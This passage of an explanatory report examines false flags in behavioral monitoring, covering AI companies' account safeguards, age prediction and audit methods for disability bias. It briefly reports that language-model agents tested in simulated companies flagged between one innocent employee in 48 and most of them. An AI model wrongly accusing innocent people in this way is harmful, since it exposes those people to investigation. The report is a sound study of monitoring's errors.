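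Being open with a security office can lead to an investigation. Senate Commerce Committee staff describe a foreign-born veteran who reported online harassment by conspiratorial groups. The Commerce Department unit responded by investigating the veteran, which delayed the transfer of their security clearance by two years. Officials eventually decided the allegations had no merit. The case did not involve a diagnosis, but it gives employees a reason to be careful about what they volunteer.

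People can also wait to disclose until they are flagged, which protects the privacy of those who never are. But an explanation offered after an accusation can look like an excuse, and a deadline like California's ten days leaves little time to get a first diagnosis.

When many people stay silent, their employers also lose information. RAND warns that officials who don't know how many neurodivergent people they employ may assume that such employees are few and face no systemic barriers. Beaghley and colleagues suggest a voluntary survey of clearance applicants, analyzed independently and separately from the decision on each application. Applicants would have to trust that separation, and the least likely to answer may be those with the most to lose.

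Sometimes people can avoid the dilemma by describing their behavior without giving its cause. RAND recommends offering accommodations such as noise-canceling headphones and a choice of desk to all employees, so that nobody has to declare a disability to get them. An employer could also let anyone register night work or the use of a screen magnifier as normal, just as some already exempt frequent travelers from location alerts. Dishonest employees could register too, so each exemption should cover only the behavior it names. A registered night worker who began copying unfamiliar files would still trigger a flag. Registration would help less for people with irregular habits, who can't predict their unusual days.

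## What AI oversight tools watch and what their operators disclose

AI oversight tools either watch how people use AI systems or use AI to watch people for misconduct. Operators' documents from 2025 and 2026 seldom describe a behavioral baseline, although the tools sound like the baseline systems that security vendors sell. Most of these documents describe software that classifies the content of a request, adds up risky requests over time or looks for links between accounts. The clearest sign of a tool comparing users' activity with their own history is in an OpenAI alert meant to protect users from someone else getting into their account.

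### How AI companies monitor accounts

The simplest checks examine one request at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that its software automatically blocks requests that may indicate prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity use, such as writing ransomware. A check on content alone should treat the same request alike regardless of the account's age or the time of day.

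Other checks depend on what an account does over time. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to customers who connect their own software to Claude depend on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account. OpenAI describes its checks in *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’*, *Cybersecurity checks*, *Safety checks* and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

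| OpenAI check | Trigger | Consequence | Review and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity alert | Unexpected locations or devices, sudden spikes in activity, more simultaneous logins than usual | Warning, sometimes loss of features | User secures the account, then contacts support |
| Cybersecurity monitoring | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Temporary loss of access for a user or a whole organization | Human review and warnings before an individual user loses access; support can restore access before the seven days are up |
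| Repeated high-risk requests, currently in biology and chemistry | Repeated high risk ratings | Warning email, then loss of access if the requests continue, usually for seven days | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual user |
| Check on a single request | Biological or cybersecurity content | Delay or no answer | Feedback button, or support if blocks recur |

Only the suspicious activity alert seems to compare users with their own past, which OpenAI implies with words such as "unexpected" and "than usual" but does not state. OpenAI gives no lookback period, threshold or error rate. Anthropic similarly says it pauses organizations for "unusual activity". Members can request a review, but Anthropic does not explain what makes the activity unusual.

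The boundary between judging a request and judging a person is not always clear. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that feedback on a mistaken block "does not immediately remove account-level checks". Some accounts therefore face extra scrutiny after the blocked request, even though OpenAI's check on a single request sounds limited to that request.

OpenAI also doesn't disclose whether its thresholds depend on the number of risky requests or on their share of a user's total. The choice would matter to people with intense, narrow interests. Suppose a classifier wrongly rates 1% of innocent biology questions as high-risk, and five such ratings in a week trigger a warning. Someone who asks 20 biology questions a week will practically never get a warning. Someone fascinated by viruses who asks 400 has a 37% chance of one each week, if the mistakes are independent. If the threshold were instead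 5% of a week's requests, the occasional user would get a warning after one mistake, which has an 18% chance of happening each week, while the enthusiast would get one only after 20 mistakes.

A flag can also affect people who did nothing to cause it. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can label each user's requests with a code called a safety identifier. If it doesn't, suspicious cybersecurity activity by one user can cause the whole organization to lose access. Identifiers protect the other users. But when OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its biology or chemistry rules, it blocks that person's identifier and cannot reverse the block.

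None of these pages gives flag rates by group, so readers can only infer from the triggers which innocent users are most at risk. New accounts have little history to compare current activity against. People who switch between devices or connect through private networks will look inconsistent more often than people with one laptop at home. In *Possible False Positive Suspension Caused by Remote Work and Multi-Device Usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user guesses that working remotely on several devices led to a suspension.

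Users of assistive technology might find a restriction harder to remove than to avoid. OpenAI advises people whose restrictions persist to disable browser extensions and automation tools. Some disabled people need such tools to read or operate a web page, so following the advice would leave them unable to use the service.

### Misuse visible only across many requests

Checking requests one by one would miss some real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude's answers to train its own models, a practice called distillation. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which a student could also innocently request. The accounts stood out because they sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used data about the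 requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation in which the accounts also asked for help with routine tasks, such as extracting usernames, formatting worksheets and polishing work reports. No filter could sensibly block these requests. Their purpose became clear only alongside the accounts' other requests, including requests for code to automate logins across several social media platforms.

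This is a good argument for looking at patterns, but not necessarily for using baselines. Anthropic's evidence against DeepSeek was that accounts resembled each other too closely, whereas a baseline system looks for people who differ from the norm. The two methods would also put different innocent people at risk. A class working on the same assignment at the same hour, or a family sharing a payment card, could look coordinated. Someone whose habits nobody shares should be less likely than average to be suspected of coordination.

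Other investigations began with outside information. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI connected banned accounts to published reports about known hacking groups; one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that misuse is seldom confined to one platform, so even a complete record of a person's ChatGPT use would show only part of the misuse.

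Threat reports describe cases where monitoring worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases show that monitoring catches real offenders, but they don't show how many innocent accounts the company examined or restricted.

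### Account bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes figures on the mistakes it has corrected. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that reproduces Anthropic's disclosures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals upheld |
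|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose to nearly eight times the previous level and successful appeals to about 25 times. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase. Its detection may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban, or a different mix of people may have appealed. Some of the successful appeals may also concern bans from earlier periods, and Anthropic has warned that its responses are slower than normal.

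The 10.6% is a share of appeals, not a false-positive rate. The report doesn't include the number of innocent accounts or the number of wrongful bans, both of which are needed to calculate that rate.

The appeals give only a rough range for the number of wrongful bans. If every reversal corrected a mistake and no other ban was wrong, 42,000 bans were wrongful, or 0.37% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million were wrongful. The first figure is probably too low, since some innocent people will give up, switch to another company's chatbot or fail to persuade the reviewer. The second is probably too high, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. Appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans in that period, and about 5% in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic reported 35,000 appeals and 690,000 bans.

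Counts of successful appeals can also hide a difference in wrongful bans between groups. If Anthropic wrongly banned night workers twice as often as day workers, but night workers appealed those bans half as often, both groups would have the same number of successful appeals per user. Anthropic does not break the figures down by group or by reason for the ban. One listed reason, creating an account from an unsupported location, is unrelated to how unusual a person's behavior is.

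In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Without that notice, a user who gets a weaker answer might not suspect a flag, and so could not contest the decision.

### Verified access to cybersecurity and biology tools

OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity monitoring may occasionally flag legitimate research, and expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. That small portion could still include much of the work of legitimate security researchers. If security research made up 0.5% of traffic and the safeguards interrupted a fifth of it, those interruptions would affect only 0.1% of all traffic.

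AI companies try to reduce these interruptions by verifying people who have a legitimate reason to make requests that look risky. OpenAI's program is called *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026, on paid plans only. Both resemble the exemption for frequent travelers in workplace software, which works well for people whose reason is easy to recognize and prove.

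Independent researchers benefit less from these programs. Anthropic asks applicants to verify their identity and describe their security work, and individuals can receive only the Defense level. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a hardware security key.

Access for biology depends even more on belonging to an institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for vetted organizations, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions. In the latter, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". A diabetes researcher complains on the company's forum, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, of an extra check at every turn of the conversation and occasional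 blocks on benign requests. Another user objects that researchers in small labs often pay for personal accounts because they can't get an organizational one. The posts don't show how common these problems are, but they do show that institutional access doesn't help everyone the safeguards hinder. An amateur with a deep interest in infectious disease would have the same trouble and no employer to vouch for them.

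### Estimating age from behavior

In January 2026, OpenAI began using people's behavior to estimate whether they are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how long an account has existed, when the user is typically active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. The prediction can change, so OpenAI may reclassify an adult's account as a minor's after months of use.

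OpenAI's model estimates whether someone's use looks like a minor's, not whether they have done something wrong. OpenAI does not describe comparing users with their own past behavior, so a long record of steady habits would protect an adult only if those habits looked adult.

An adult whose account the model misclassifies keeps the account, but OpenAI limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Since August 2026, the same classification has placed people in a separate product that also reminds them to take breaks and can redirect those who seem to be taking a shortcut on homework (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). An adult student could find this patronizing and inconvenient.

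New users are probably at higher risk, because account age is one of the signals and OpenAI defaults to the safer version when its information is incomplete. Some security vendors instead wait until they have a user's history before flagging anyone. The effect on night-time users is harder to predict, since OpenAI doesn't disclose which hours make someone look young. The model might also underestimate the age of an autistic adult with an intense interest in something popular with teenagers. These are guesses based on the list of signals, and OpenAI has published no measurements that would test them.

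The only available error rate is for minors classified as adults. Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had made this mistake about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version but gives no rate. If 10% of users were minors, and the system missed 12% of those and misclassified 5% of adults, it would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults among every 1,000 users. About a third of the people in the teen version would be adults. The 5% is an assumption, but the example shows why the 12% can't substitute for the missing rate for adults. Treating more doubtful cases as minors would lower the 12% but misclassify more adults.

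Adults can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, depending on the country, both. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona deletes them within seven days. The help page gives an email address for objections but doesn't describe a human review of the prediction. According to TechRadar, many people mind the extra step less than being misread by a chatbot and having to hand over more personal details to correct it.

 

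Unlike most remedies for false flags, age verification has a lasting effect. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. An adult with unusual habits therefore has to prove their age only once, though verification is not available for every account.

### Employers' monitoring of AI use

Companies also watch what their staff type into AI systems. Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management looks for risky prompts and sensitive responses in the company's Copilot assistants and in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Microsoft's *Risky AI usage*. It combines these content detections with other signals into a risk level for each user.

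Microsoft explains that a Purview policy starts to assess a user only after a triggering event, such as a resignation date in the personnel system or a serious alert about leaked data. A good trigger can greatly reduce false flags. In the earlier example of 4,000 staff and five malicious insiders, the detector's precision was about 5%. If a trigger first narrowed the field to 200 people, including four of the insiders, precision would rise to about 48%. The detector would flag about four innocent people instead of 80, but it would never assess the fifth insider.

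Microsoft's *Use Generative AI app activities as policy triggers* (2025) announced that customers could bring people under a policy based on how they use AI apps. Someone with dyslexia who relies on a chatbot to draft every email gives the software far more prompts to judge than a colleague who rarely uses one. If each prompt has a small chance of looking risky, the heavier user is more likely to come under scrutiny. Microsoft gives no flag rates that would show whether this happens.

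Purview hides users' names from reviewers by default, according to Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates*. This should limit the influence of prejudice, but a reviewer who doesn't know whose activity it is may also miss an innocent explanation, such as that this colleague always works at night.

Guidance for the defense industry describes baselines more explicitly. *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from INSA, a US association of intelligence agency staff and contractors, describes AI that builds baseline profiles from login habits, file access and communication, then flags departures from them for review. The paper also recommends looking for "disengagement" in the form of changes in tone and drops in productivity.

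Those signs have many innocent causes. Depression, exhaustion after months of masking, or a change of medication could make someone write more curtly and get less done. INSA cautions that not every disengaged employee is a threat, and that models can misinterpret behavior and reinforce bias. It wants human analysts to make the decisions, using the output only as support. But it wants employers to notice and evaluate every pattern of disengagement, which would put many unhappy or unwell people under review. It gives no error rate for these methods.

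### AI agents that read the context

Some researchers hope that AI agents will make fewer of these mistakes because they can consider why someone acted unusually. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues argue in *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) that telling misconduct from legitimate but unusual behavior requires knowledge of a person's role, current task, the data involved and the wider organization. They say that fixed rules and trained models both produce far more false positives than analysts can review because neither reasons about this context. An agent could build a model of normal behavior for each user and role, then explain why an event looks suspicious.

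The proposal addresses a weakness of baselines, which don't show why someone's behavior changed. An agent with access to outage reports could use one to explain why an on-call engineer had suddenly logged in to a server. It could also explain changes caused by a monthly report, a new project or a promotion, since these all leave a record at work.

Personal reasons usually leave no such record in the company's files. An employee might work at 3 a.m. because of a delayed body clock, or in bursts because of ADHD. An agent might find the reason by reading more of the employee's messages, which would lower the risk of a false flag but reduce the employee's privacy.

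Ciocarlie and colleagues also value agents because they are consistent, since they don't tire, and because one agent can easily be copied across many organizations. Both qualities could make a bias worse. If an agent wrongly flagged night work as suspicious, its copies would do the same at every company that used them, whereas the mistakes of tired human reviewers vary from day to day.

The paper reports no trial of such an agent, though it acknowledges that agents' outputs vary, need verification and are difficult to benchmark. The language models tested in simulated companies named anywhere from one innocent employee in 48 to most of them. Ciocarlie and colleagues consider human review of every flagged event too slow to stop an insider who is already taking data. That argument is harder to reconcile with INSA's advice, because an agent fast enough to stop the theft would have to act before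 anyone had asked an innocent employee for an explanation.

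## How to audit an AI oversight tool for false flags

An organization that runs an oversight tool can measure much of what vendors don't publish. It knows whom the tool flagged, how long those people had worked there and what happened to them afterward. It usually doesn't know who is disabled or who did something wrong without being flagged. It may also have too few people in some groups to tell a real difference from chance. The procedure below uses a workplace as an example, but exam companies and AI companies could follow the same steps.

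### Counting people as well as flags

The auditor starts with a list of everyone the tool monitored during the year, including people who have since left, because some may have resigned or lost their jobs after a flag. For each person, the auditor records whether the tool flagged them, whether a reviewer escalated the case to an investigator, whether the organization imposed a sanction such as suspending an account, and whether and when it cleared them. The main result is the share of innocent people in each group who reach each stage.

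The auditor should report the number of people flagged and the number of flags per flagged person, because the total number of flags can mislead. Suppose a tool raises 60 flags on 1,000 day workers and 60 on 1,000 night workers, all of them innocent. If the day workers' flags fall on 60 people and the night workers' fall on six, those six have each gone through ten reviews. Counting only the people flagged would make the night workers look better off.

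Groups that fare equally at the first stage may fare differently later. If the tool flags day and night workers at the same rate, but reviewers escalate 10% of the flagged day workers and 30% of the flagged night workers, an innocent night worker is three times as likely to face an investigation.

The periods being compared also have to match. At a false-positive rate of 0.135% a day, the chance of a false flag is 29% over a working year but about 16% over half a year. A recruit who joined in the middle of the year would therefore seem much less likely to be falsely flagged than an established colleague with the same daily rate. Comparing a recruit's first 90 days with the same 90 days for colleagues avoids this.

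The auditor should also note which comparison produced each flag, because raising the flagging threshold for people with short histories may help recruits but not night workers whom the tool compares with their peers.

### Investigating people the tool did not flag

Organizations normally investigate only the people their tool flags, so they don't learn whether anyone else is guilty. Economists call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures calculated only from observed outcomes may misrepresent an algorithm's performance.

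Suppose a company uses a tool to detect staff who paste confidential files into chatbots, and 10% of both day and night workers have done so.

| | Day workers | Night workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers flagged | 30 | 60 |
| Innocent people flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Rule-breakers not flagged | 70 | 40 |
| Innocent people not flagged | 880 | 810 |
| Apparent share of rule-breakers, from flagged people only | 3% | 6% |
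| True share of rule-breakers | 10% | 10% |
| False-positive rate, treating all unflagged people as innocent | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| True false-positive rate | 2.2% | 10.0% |

Because the tool catches a larger share of the night workers who break the rule, the company would wrongly conclude that night workers break it twice as often, and it could use that to justify flagging them more. The false-positive rates are still nearly right, because most unflagged people are innocent. If the company assumed that no more than 20% of either group broke the rule, it could show without extra investigation that innocent night workers were at least 3.8 times as likely to be flagged as other innocent workers.

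Random investigations are therefore needed mainly to test the defense that one group really does break the rules more often. If the company investigated 200 unflagged people from each group, it would expect to find about 15 rule-breakers among the day workers and nine among the night workers. Scaled up to all unflagged workers, this implies about 70 undetected rule-breakers on days, give or take roughly 30, and about 40 on nights, give or take roughly 20. These estimates are too imprecise to prove that the two groups break the rules equally often, but precise enough to show that the figures of 3% and 6% are wrong.

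Tax authorities already audit some people at random. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses line-by-line audits of 71,900 randomly sampled US taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, because the 791,900 audits that the Internal Revenue Service selected for risk in 2014 don't represent taxpayers in general. However, even the random audits understate evasion by people with high incomes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), another study of tax audits, reports that a random sample of just 10% can cut bias in population estimates by a factor of more than 2.5.

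A small pilot can show where further checks would be most useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which researchers use an AI model to label job postings and then check some of the labels by hand. For one model, the first 350 postings were enough to show that missed cases accounted for 91% of the bias in the researchers' estimate, so the next checks belonged among postings the model had not labeled. In another test, where false positives were plentiful, a pilot of 400 records was too small to settle where to check next, while one of 1,500 indicated that the checks belonged among the labeled records.

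Investigators' mistakes can make the tool look more accurate than it is. If they wrongly found 20 of the 90 flagged but innocent night workers guilty, the measured false-positive rate for night workers would fall from 9.6% to 7.6%. Training a model on those verdicts can spread the harm. In the experiments in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), labels that exaggerated one group's fraud raised that group's false-positive rate. The auditor can reduce this problem by mixing flagged and randomly chosen cases without telling investigators which are which.

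Randomly investigating unflagged employees accomplishes little for insider threat. In the earlier example of 4,000 staff and five malicious insiders, a detector that catches 90% of insiders misses an average of one for every two such companies. Investigating 200 unflagged employees would almost certainly find no insiders. Because insiders are so rare, the flag rate is already a good estimate of the false-positive rate, so the intrusion is hard to justify.

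### Finding out who belongs to each group

Personnel records show who is new, who has changed roles and who has been on leave. The auditor can identify people with irregular hours from the logs, but should use logs from before the audit year. Otherwise the same odd week could both put someone in the irregular group and trigger the flag, which would guarantee a difference between the groups.

Disability is harder to audit. One solution is for an outside body to hold the sensitive data and return only totals, as the Dutch national statistics office did for a 2023 audit of DUO, the country's student finance agency. DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to check for improperly claimed grants. The profile was a fixed rule, with no baseline, that scored students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*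 (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how DUO supplied the profile's data and the statistics office supplied totals by migration background. The profile was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background high-risk as students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

The disparity had gone unnoticed for over ten years, while the profile scored more than 350,000 students. By 2010, people already knew that DUO staff mainly chose vocational students with non-Dutch-sounding names for home visits, but nobody looked further into the profile, according to a report quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The government later announced €61 million in compensation.

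A statistics office with access to health records could provide similar totals for autism or ADHD, although these would leave out people without a diagnosis. Most employers would have to use a confidential survey run by an outsider. The survey should go to everyone and ask about habits and assistive software as well as diagnoses, so that people who don't want to name a condition can still describe what the tool might flag as unusual.

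Refusals can bias the result considerably. Suppose a tool falsely flags 16 of 200 autistic employees, or 8%. If 80% of the unflagged ones disclose their autism but only 40% of the flagged ones do, because they trust the employer less, the survey results will include about six flagged people among 154, or 4%, which is half the true rate. A survey could also overstate the rate if people with a grievance were more willing to answer. The survey body can roughly gauge this bias by comparing the flag rates of everyone who answered and everyone who refused, which doesn't require knowing anybody's diagnosis.

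Holstege and colleagues offer a clustering tool for audits where no group data exist. It begins with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which flags vary most, to isolate the kinds of people the system flags unusually often. It then checks the most extreme cluster on data it didn't use for splitting, correcting for the number of clusters tested. In the DUO data, this cluster contained more vocational students and more students who lived near their parents, which matched the known disparity.

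The match is less impressive than it sounds, since education and distance were part of the profile. In an office, the same method might show that a monitoring tool flags people who work at night on several devices. But it wouldn't show how many of them are autistic, and it could miss neurodivergent people if they were spread across many clusters. Holstege and colleagues present their tool as a starting point for human experts, and it is useful for that.

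### How many people an audit needs

An audit that finds no significant difference may just be too small. If p₁ and p₂ are the false-positive rates of two equally large groups, the number of people needed is approximately

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 is based on the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the audit's power) and 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none (its significance level). For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or the roughly 1,140 people per group mentioned earlier.

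| False-positive rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 6% | 370 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |

A very large comparison group somewhat reduces the number of autistic employees needed. An employer with tens of thousands of non-autistic staff would still need roughly 500 to 750 autistic employees to tell 2% from 4%, depending on the statistical test. If 1% of staff disclosed that they were autistic, the employer would need a workforce of at least 50,000.

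Most employers are far smaller. One with 10,000 staff and the same disclosure rate would have 100 autistic employees to study. If the tool falsely flagged four of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, or half to five times their colleagues' 2%. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a fairness audit of software that reviews requests for medical treatment, sets a good example by treating any comparison with statistical power below 80% as inconclusive, not as evidence of fairness.

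Audits of autistic or ADHD employees therefore have to pool data from several organizations. Adding the numbers together can create a disparity that doesn't exist at any of them. Suppose a technology company's tool flags 6% of staff and a retailer's flags 1%, and each flags autistic and non-autistic staff at the same rate. If the technology company has 300 autistic employees and 5,000 others, and the retailer has 100 and 15,000, the combined flag rate is 4.8% for autistic staff and 2.3% for everyone else. The auditor should instead compare autistic and non-autistic staff within each company, then average the differences.

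Adjusting for job role within a company serves the same purpose, since administrators may trigger more flags than clerks. But the auditor should not adjust for everything. If autistic employees trigger more flags because more of them work at night, comparing them only with other night workers would hide the effect the audit is meant to detect.

For people who return from leave, the auditor can compare each person's flags in the three months after the leave with those in the three months before it. This requires no separate comparison group and accounts for stable differences between people. Recruits have no earlier period, but the auditor can compare flags from their first months with those from their second year.

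### Small and varied groups

An average false-flag rate for all neurodivergent employees may hide a serious problem for some of them, but dividing them into smaller groups soon leaves very few people in each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic.

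Herlihy and colleagues estimate the rates for such groups by using data from related ones. In a workplace, their method would estimate the false-positive rate for autistic recruits by combining the overall rate, an effect of being autistic, an effect of being new and an extra effect of being both. It keeps each effect small unless the data support a larger one. In their tests, this was considerably more accurate than calculating every group's rate separately, especially for small groups.

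Borrowing data from other groups can also hide the people an audit is meant to find. *SureMap* (2024) explains that separate estimates are unbiased but unreliable for small groups, while pooled estimates are steadier but usually biased. Suppose a tool flags four of 20 autistic recruits, or 20%, while the overall rate is 2%. A method that gives one-fifth of the weight to the recruits' own rate and the rest to the overall rate would report 5.6% for the recruits.

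This concern remains even when a method does well in a simulation. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test scores, simulated groups that were similar to each other. A method that pulled estimates for groups of three or fewer people strongly toward the average did well, but the study attributes this largely to how the simulation was set up. Real groups of disabled people might differ much more from the average.

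The auditor should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates or, if the counts could identify someone, give them only to a trusted reviewer. When a group has 20 people and four flags, reading the four cases will reveal more than another statistical model. Disabled people should help review the cases. A screen-reader user, for example, may recognize at once that a burst of keystrokes flagged as suspicious is ordinary navigation. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), based on interviews with blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings, argues for audits that draw on disabled people's own experience of the errors.

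### Replay tests

An auditor can also test the tool without knowing who is disabled. In a replay test, the auditor runs a copy of the tool on innocent work histories, changes one feature of each history and runs it again. The task stays the same, so both versions open the same files and download the same amount of data. Four changes are particularly relevant:

- **New starter:** delete all but the last ten days of history.
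- **Irregular hours:** move the same work to the night, or concentrate it into fewer days.
- **Screen-reader user:** replace mouse clicks with the keyboard commands and application events that a screen reader produces.
- **Return from leave:** blank out six months before the final week.

The test compares each history with an altered copy of itself, so it needs fewer histories than a population study needs people. About 400 are enough to detect a rise in the flag rate from 2% to 4%, provided the change never removes a flag. Suppose an auditor shifts the activity in 1,000 histories to nighttime. If the tool flags 15 histories in both versions, 5 only in the original and 45 only in the night version, the change of hour almost certainly caused the increase in flags.

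When the tool compares employees with their peers, the auditor should change one employee's records at a time and leave the colleagues' records alone, because moving a whole team to night hours would also change the peer baseline. Running the test on a copy keeps the invented histories out of real baselines.

For tools built on language models, the auditor should first run each history through the tool several times, unchanged. If a model flags a history at random in 10% of runs, two runs on that same history will disagree 18% of the time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, discusses research showing that this kind of instability can look like bias against a group.

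Résumé screening also provides a precedent for the replay test. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT compared two otherwise identical résumés and usually preferred the one without a disability-related leadership award, scholarship and presentation. The researchers knew what to add because a résumé can mention a disability, but activity logs rarely do, so an auditor has to decide what an autistic employee's log looks like and may end up testing a stereotype.

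Recordings donated by disabled volunteers would be more realistic than invented ones. Even with these, a replay test can't show how many employees with ADHD work at night, and neither can a simulated company. A replay test also doesn't test the reviewer unless the auditor adds some of the resulting flags to the normal queue, as Duolingo did with fake alerts. And a vendor that knows the test histories in advance can tune its product to pass.

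### What counts as passing

An auditor has to decide which rates should be equal before seeing the results, or the organization may choose whichever measure looks best.

| Criterion | What the auditor must know | How an unfair tool could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | Whom the tool flagged | By flagging mostly guilty people in one group and mostly innocent people in the other |
| Equal false-positive rates | Whom the tool flagged and who was innocent | By missing far more guilty people in one group |
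| Equal precision | Which flagged people were guilty | By flagging more innocent people in a group where wrongdoing is more common |

In general, no tool can meet all three criteria at once if the groups' true risk differs, according to earlier proofs reviewed in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). For example, the bank that accurately sorted its accounts into two risk classes had equal precision for new and established customers but very unequal false-positive rates.

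Equal flag rates are the easiest criterion to check. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that discrimination analyses often compare selection rates partly because this doesn't require knowing who is guilty. But a useless tool can pass this check. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites a warning that auditors who focus narrowly on equal selection rates may be "rubber-stamping" flawed systems.

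The best main criterion for false flags is the false-positive rate (or the flag rate, for insider threat), because it measures an innocent person's risk of being flagged. Precision is a poor criterion for insider threat, since a company with five insiders has too few to estimate it separately for autistic and non-autistic staff. Precision for the whole workforce is still worth reporting, along with the detection rate.

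A pass should also require evidence that the two groups' false-flag rates are similar. The auditor could set a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and pass the tool only if the confidence interval for the difference stays within it. If both groups' true rates are 2%, showing that one group isn't worse off by more than this margin takes about 770 people in each group. The auditor also needs to set a maximum false-flag rate, because a tool that falsely flags 30% of people in both groups treats them equally but is still bad.

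### Secrecy, privacy and cover for attackers

An auditor can compare groups and run replay tests without learning the tool's thresholds, and can publish flag rates without naming the triggers. This addresses much of the objection vendors may raise, that an audit would reveal how to evade their software. Some information would still leak. A thief who learned that the tool flags new accounts most often might prefer to steal from an old one, although attackers can probably guess that already. The choice of auditor matters more. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* lists limited access and financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit among the known problems, so using an auditor whom the vendor pays and can dismiss is not a convincing way to resolve the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny.

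The privacy objection is stronger, because an audit for disability bias creates a new set of sensitive data and random investigations intrude on people who attracted no suspicion. An outside survey body can limit the data problem by returning only totals and withholding very small ones. Investigators can limit the intrusion by starting with existing records and questioning someone only if they find a specific sign of wrongdoing. People selected at random are at least not being accused of anything. After the DUO scandal, the Dutch education minister stopped using the risk profiles and had the agency check students at random.

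Looser thresholds can make attackers harder to detect, as the earlier arithmetic for recruits showed. The audit should measure this effect by planting the same simulated theft in each replayed history. Suppose a change for 1,000 night workers reduces the number falsely flagged in a year from 60 to 20 but lowers the detection of thefts from 90% to 80%. If one night worker in 1,000 is a thief, the company spares 400 innocent people a false flag for every additional thief it misses. A bank and a nuclear laboratory might reasonably choose differently given those figures.

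Keeping the current threshold also favors some people, since peer comparisons already make those with unusually low activity less likely to be flagged. An employer that won't change the threshold can still reduce the harm of a false flag by having a reviewer ask the flagged person privately about the activity before anyone suspends their account or informs their manager.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for monitoring students and workers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duties will now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as exams and employment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

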